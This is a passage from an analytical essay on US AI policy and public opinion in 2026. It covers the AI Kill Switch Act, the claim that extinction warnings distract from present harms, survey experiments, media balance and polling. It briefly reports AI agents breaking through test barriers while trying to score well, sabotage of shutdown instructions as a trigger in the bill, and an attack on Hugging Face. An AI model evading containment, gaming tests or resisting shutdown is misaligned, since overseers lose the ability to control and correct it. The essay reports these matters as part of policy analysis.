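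A donation also doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who ended up supporting state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. The money may be more effective at getting lobbyists a hearing, as one would expect from Kalla and Broockman's experiment.

### Congress since October

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, so the new majority has a reason to act.

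The AI Kill Switch Act is among the bills furthest from Huang's advice. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The department could act, for example, if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or if unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

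Lieu and Moran gave the attack as the reason for their bill, and they acted within two days of the disclosure. This is unusually good evidence of a cause, but the cause was an incident rather than an executive's statement. The bill might not cover a repeat of the attack. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

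In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that companies might treat the bill's legal requirements as a ceiling and stop competing on safety. He also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. These are better arguments against the bill than calling the danger a hoax. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the old Congress ended in early January.

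Members of Congress have plainly taken some of their language from executives' warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, argued that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say nobody can control the technology. On election night Senator Jon Ossoff spoke of "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, the main danger in Amodei's September essay. Researchers had used that term for decades, but lawmakers added the requirement only after that autumn's warnings. The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it, because the Hugging Face attack and the election came in the same months.

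Turning any of this into law will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. That is 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than the Democrats have. Someone who dismisses a warning therefore has to convince far fewer people than someone who gives one. While Trump agrees with Huang, 34 senators are enough to stop any AI law, so the absence of such a law is poor evidence that Huang persuaded anybody.

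Export controls are a better test of his influence because he has made a specific request about them. In November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. House leaders of both parties then backed adding further chip limits to the defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

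## What executives' framing does to public understanding

Members of Congress answer to voters, and most voters know this dispute only from headlines and interview clips. Huang says warnings of catastrophe scare people away from study, jobs and investment that would benefit them. Some critics of the whole industry also object to these warnings, saying they draw attention away from harms AI already causes. This argument is known as the distraction claim.

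### Whether warnings scare people away

Huang has complained all year that negative messaging about AI scares people, though he has focused on different groups. In January, he was talking about investors. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* quotes him as saying that 90% of the messaging was about the end of the world and pessimism, and that this was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". In July, he said "We're scaring people" about the effect of job-loss forecasts on workers, according to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*. By September, he was talking about students deciding whether to go to college.

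The claim about investment is the easiest to check, and Huang himself supplied evidence against it. He reportedly told Klein that $500 billion of venture capital had gone into companies built around AI in the previous six months. Two months after that interview, Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price. Huang could reply that investors would have spent even more without the warnings, or that they spent the money on the wrong things, since his January remark was about investment that makes AI safer. But most of the people giving the warnings also want more spending on safety.

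More Americans have started using AI even as fear of it has grown. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who had never used an AI tool fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Fear may still have led some people to use AI less than they otherwise would have.

Huang's best evidence comes from radiology. In a survey of 484 students at British medical schools, published in 2020 by Cherry Sit and colleagues, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider becoming radiologists. In a Canadian survey a year earlier, about a sixth of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had put them off. These students may have heard many things about AI besides Hinton's forecast, and their answers don't show which careers they went on to choose.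 American hospitals still fill nearly all their radiology training places. Even so, these surveys suggest that a confident and mistaken forecast about jobs can discourage people from entering a profession that needs them.

College enrolment is harder to interpret. Total enrolment rose slightly in autumn 2025 while computer science lost students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges. Young people may have avoided computer science because of forecasts like Amodei's, because recent graduates were struggling to find programming jobs, or because people like Huang had told them that nobody would need to learn to code.

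None of these figures shows whether fear of extinction keeps anyone out of college. Most students starting in autumn 2026 had enrolled before Coxon resigned, so even that year's numbers would help little. The evidence therefore somewhat supports his complaint about job forecasts, but not the version about catastrophic risk.

He also assumes that the warnings are the main reason people dislike AI. The National attributes much of the public's wariness to worries about work and energy prices, while Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, blames data centres and the flood of low-quality AI content. People whose electricity bills have gone up have a reason to resent the industry regardless of Hinton's warnings. Wilkins complains that executives treat this hostility as a messaging problem, citing an essay in which Zuckerberg found it "surprising that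 the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom".

### The distraction claim

The distraction claim became prominent in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as Price quotes it. A UK House of Lords committee later took a milder view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, but it did not rule out a catastrophe. The paper adds that even the usual list of present harms poorly describes what AI does to people in poorer countries.

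In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) applied the claim to Altman, Amodei and Musk two days after Amodei's essay. She finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She doesn't try to settle whether the executives believe what they say, because either way she sees talk of extinction as a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms.

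Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from real harms. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

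They dispute each effect in turn:

- **Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear, and some of the money could also pay for work on present harms.
- **Executives dominating policy.** They are prominent, but rich industries usually are. Tobacco and energy executives got their way by playing dangers down.
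- **Steering debate towards the future.** Companies often respond to present harms because their brands suffer. Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.
- **Laws about future AI.** Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophes.

They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. Someone who worries about AI helping terrorists may become more interested in regulating existing AI. But they concede that some trade-offs can occur. For instance, removing biased and abusive text from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but useless against a superintelligence.

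These objections work well against the claim that distraction is inevitable, but they are less convincing as proof that it doesn't happen, because a few examples of politicians dealing with present harms can't show how much more they would have done otherwise. Lennard's claim is also narrower than the one Swoboda and colleagues attack. She could be right that executives find the subject convenient even if it never distracts the public.

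### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less concerned about the harms AI causes now. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited different participants for each experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced each sample by ideology and gender.

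Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

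The participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much higher or lower people who had read the existential headlines rated each one than the control group did. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

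| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The existential headlines raised people's worry about existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one of the other three rows is negative, though all three should be if the headlines had also distracted people from present harms. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

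The single negative result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). With 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, a few results like that would be expected by chance. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Based on a calculation from the published P value, the June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. If the headlines do distract readers from present harms, the effect is probably small.

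However, the experiments measured people's responses in a single sitting, while such headlines ran for weeks in autumn 2026. Rating scales also let people say they are very worried about everything, whereas a ranking would force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and ask people to sign a petition, but their short article focuses on the ratings.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

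The claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms such as deepfakes is more plausible for institutions than for individual readers. A reader can worry about both on the same day, but newspapers have limited front-page space, foundations have fixed budgets, and legislatures have a limited number of sitting days. The experiments did not test these institutions.

Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that their concern about climate change had held up during the COVID-19 pandemic. This ran against psychologists' proposal that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear should push out an old one. Newspapers nevertheless published far less about climate change in 2020 than the year before. Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open the same possibility, that public concern persists while newsrooms turn their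 attention elsewhere.

Someone could check whether AI warnings distract from present harms by counting articles, grants and bills about those harms before and after September 2026. The elections give a rough indication of whether politicians were distracted. Data centres became a campaign issue that autumn, and a senator from a safely Republican state lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her after them. If the warnings had been a distraction, opposition to data centres should have faded.

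Huang's language can distract too. He tells governments to regulate actual harm, which sounds like the critics' demand, but he also says no new laws are needed. Lennard wants action on the harms the executives are ignoring. Because both call talk of extinction a distraction, a listener could easily think they agree.

### When prominent people contradict each other

Hardly anyone has time to study AI risk, so people rely on elite cues, which are signals from prominent people about what to think. In a series of experiments from 2003, Geoffrey Cohen gave American students descriptions of welfare policies. Liberal students supported a harsh policy if they were told Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they were told Republicans did. Most of them believed they had judged the policy on its merits.

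The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that cues like these divide the public when party leaders disagree, and that people who follow politics closely divide the most because they are the ones who hear the cues. AI had not divided Americans by party before 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. If Zaller's theory applies, Trump's "hoax" posts should have made attentive Republicans less worried without affecting Democrats. But Republicans also heard Musk endorse Amodei's essay that week, so even loyal Republicans could have been unsure which side to take.

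Arguments can persuade people even when their party's leader disagrees. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed more than 4,500 Americans persuasive messages on 24 political issues and told some of them that their own party's leader disagreed. The messages were about as persuasive to those people as to the others. A voter who hears both Trump's view and a good explanation of what happened at Hugging Face will probably be influenced by both.

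Other people average the estimates they hear. Someone who hears 0% from Huang and 10% from Hinton may settle on 5%. This feels moderate, but it rewards exaggeration, because if Hinton had said 50%, the same person would have settled on 25%.

A third response is to distrust everyone. In 2014 Rebekah Nagler found that Americans who had seen more contradictory news about nutrition were more confused about what to eat and more likely to think that scientists keep changing their minds. Her survey couldn't show which came first, but attacks on motives seem likely to have a similar effect. Huang said in January that executives who ask for regulation are "obviously" advocating for themselves. TechSpot's reporter made the same point about Huang in the article's opening paragraph, noting that his company's hardware powers the AI industry.

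Direct evidence about AI is more limited, but it suggests that listening to an argument can shift people's views a little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among 89 people surveyed before and after the public event at Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Nearly all of them had already agreed to some extent, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. It also can't show whether they would have reacted differently if an executive, a scientist or a politician had made the same argument.

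### How the press balances the two sides

Huang's claim that 90% of the messaging is pessimistic has little support. When J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined British news coverage of AI in 2018, nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and about a third of the people quoted or cited worked in the industry. That was before ChatGPT, and coverage has surely become darker since. But reporters still get much of the story from executives, so a dispute about public safety easily becomes a quarrel between chief executives.

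Journalists usually try to be fair by quoting both sides, but on climate change this misled readers. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They found that slightly over half gave about equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although most climate scientists had come to agree that people were contributing to it. In an experiment published in 2016, Derek Koehler showed that quoting one expert from each side makes readers underestimate how much experts agree, even when readers can see how many experts are on each side.

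Coverage of AI needs a different correction, because experts disagree about the size of the risk. Quoting Huang's 0% against "AI could kill everyone" leaves out the views in between, including those of the many researchers who put the risk at a few per cent and want more safety research. An accurate report would give the spread of estimates, the date each one refers to, and the policies the two men agree on.

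Some headlines tied Huang's "God complex" remark to an AI apocalypse, although he was talking about jobs. Even The National's opening sentence said he had accused executives of "spreading hysteria about artificial intelligence". An accurate headline, such as "Nvidia chief says executives who predict mass job losses think they know everything", would have been duller, but readers would have known which forecast he was attacking.

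Careless reading has also distorted another of Huang's comments. In *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*, TechRadar quotes his comment that surgeons have to inflict "pain and suffering" to save a patient and that AI is "kind of like that", and asks how much suffering he thinks people should endure. The comment follows his advice to "lean into AI" for a sustainable future. He was apparently defending the use of more fossil fuel now in the hope of cleaner energy later, a questionable argument but a much less sinister one.

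He also has a good point about language. TechRadar reports that he wants people to stop giving AI models human attributes, since they are just programs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a research review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), points out that even a verb like "says" can encourage readers to imagine somebody speaking on purpose. A reporter who writes that OpenAI's agents "wanted to escape" adds a motive that nobody observed. It is more accurate, and just as alarming, to write that the agents broke through the barriers while trying to score well on a test.

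### What the polls show

The results of polls about AI depend heavily on the question. The table lists some of the better polls, with their questions paraphrased. Gallup conducted its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank on whose podcast Huang made the "God complex" remark. The AI Policy Institute, which paid for the 2023 YouGov poll, campaigns for regulation.

| Poll of Americans | Question | Answer |
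|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war? | 70% agreed |
| YouGov, June 2025 | How concerned are you that AI could cause the end of the human race? | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Pew, August 2024 | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
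| Pew, August 2024 | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |

The 70% and the 43% are compatible. People give up nothing by agreeing that something should be a priority, and they tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Someone can also think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to prevent it. The 2023 question used the wording of a statement signed by Hinton, Altman and Amodei. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same words in 2024, so the answer also depends heavily on who is asked.

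More people support AI safety rules than fear extinction. In the Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans preferred to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris a few months earlier, so most of his party's voters either hadn't heard him or hadn't been persuaded. Gallup didn't ask how much delay people would accept, and they might be less supportive of rules that delayed a cancer drug.

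Opinion had already turned against AI before the warnings of September 2026. In Pew's surveys, which used the same question throughout, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and stayed at about half through 2025. The jump came in the year when ChatGPT became popular, the pause letter appeared and Hinton left Google, so Pew's data can't separate the effect of that year's warnings from the effect of people trying the technology themselves.

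The polls described here can't show whether Coxon, Amodei or Huang changed anyone's mind, because none of them asked the same question before and after Coxon's resignation. Even a clear shift in opinion in autumn 2026 would be hard to attribute to them, because within a few weeks investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face attack, the president called the danger a hoax and then signed an accord about it, and candidates spent millions of dollars on advertisements. To isolate the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have to re-interview the same people and ask separately about extinction, jobs and data centres. The NBC exit poll in November asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter afraid of superintelligence and one annoyed about an electricity bill would have given the same answer.
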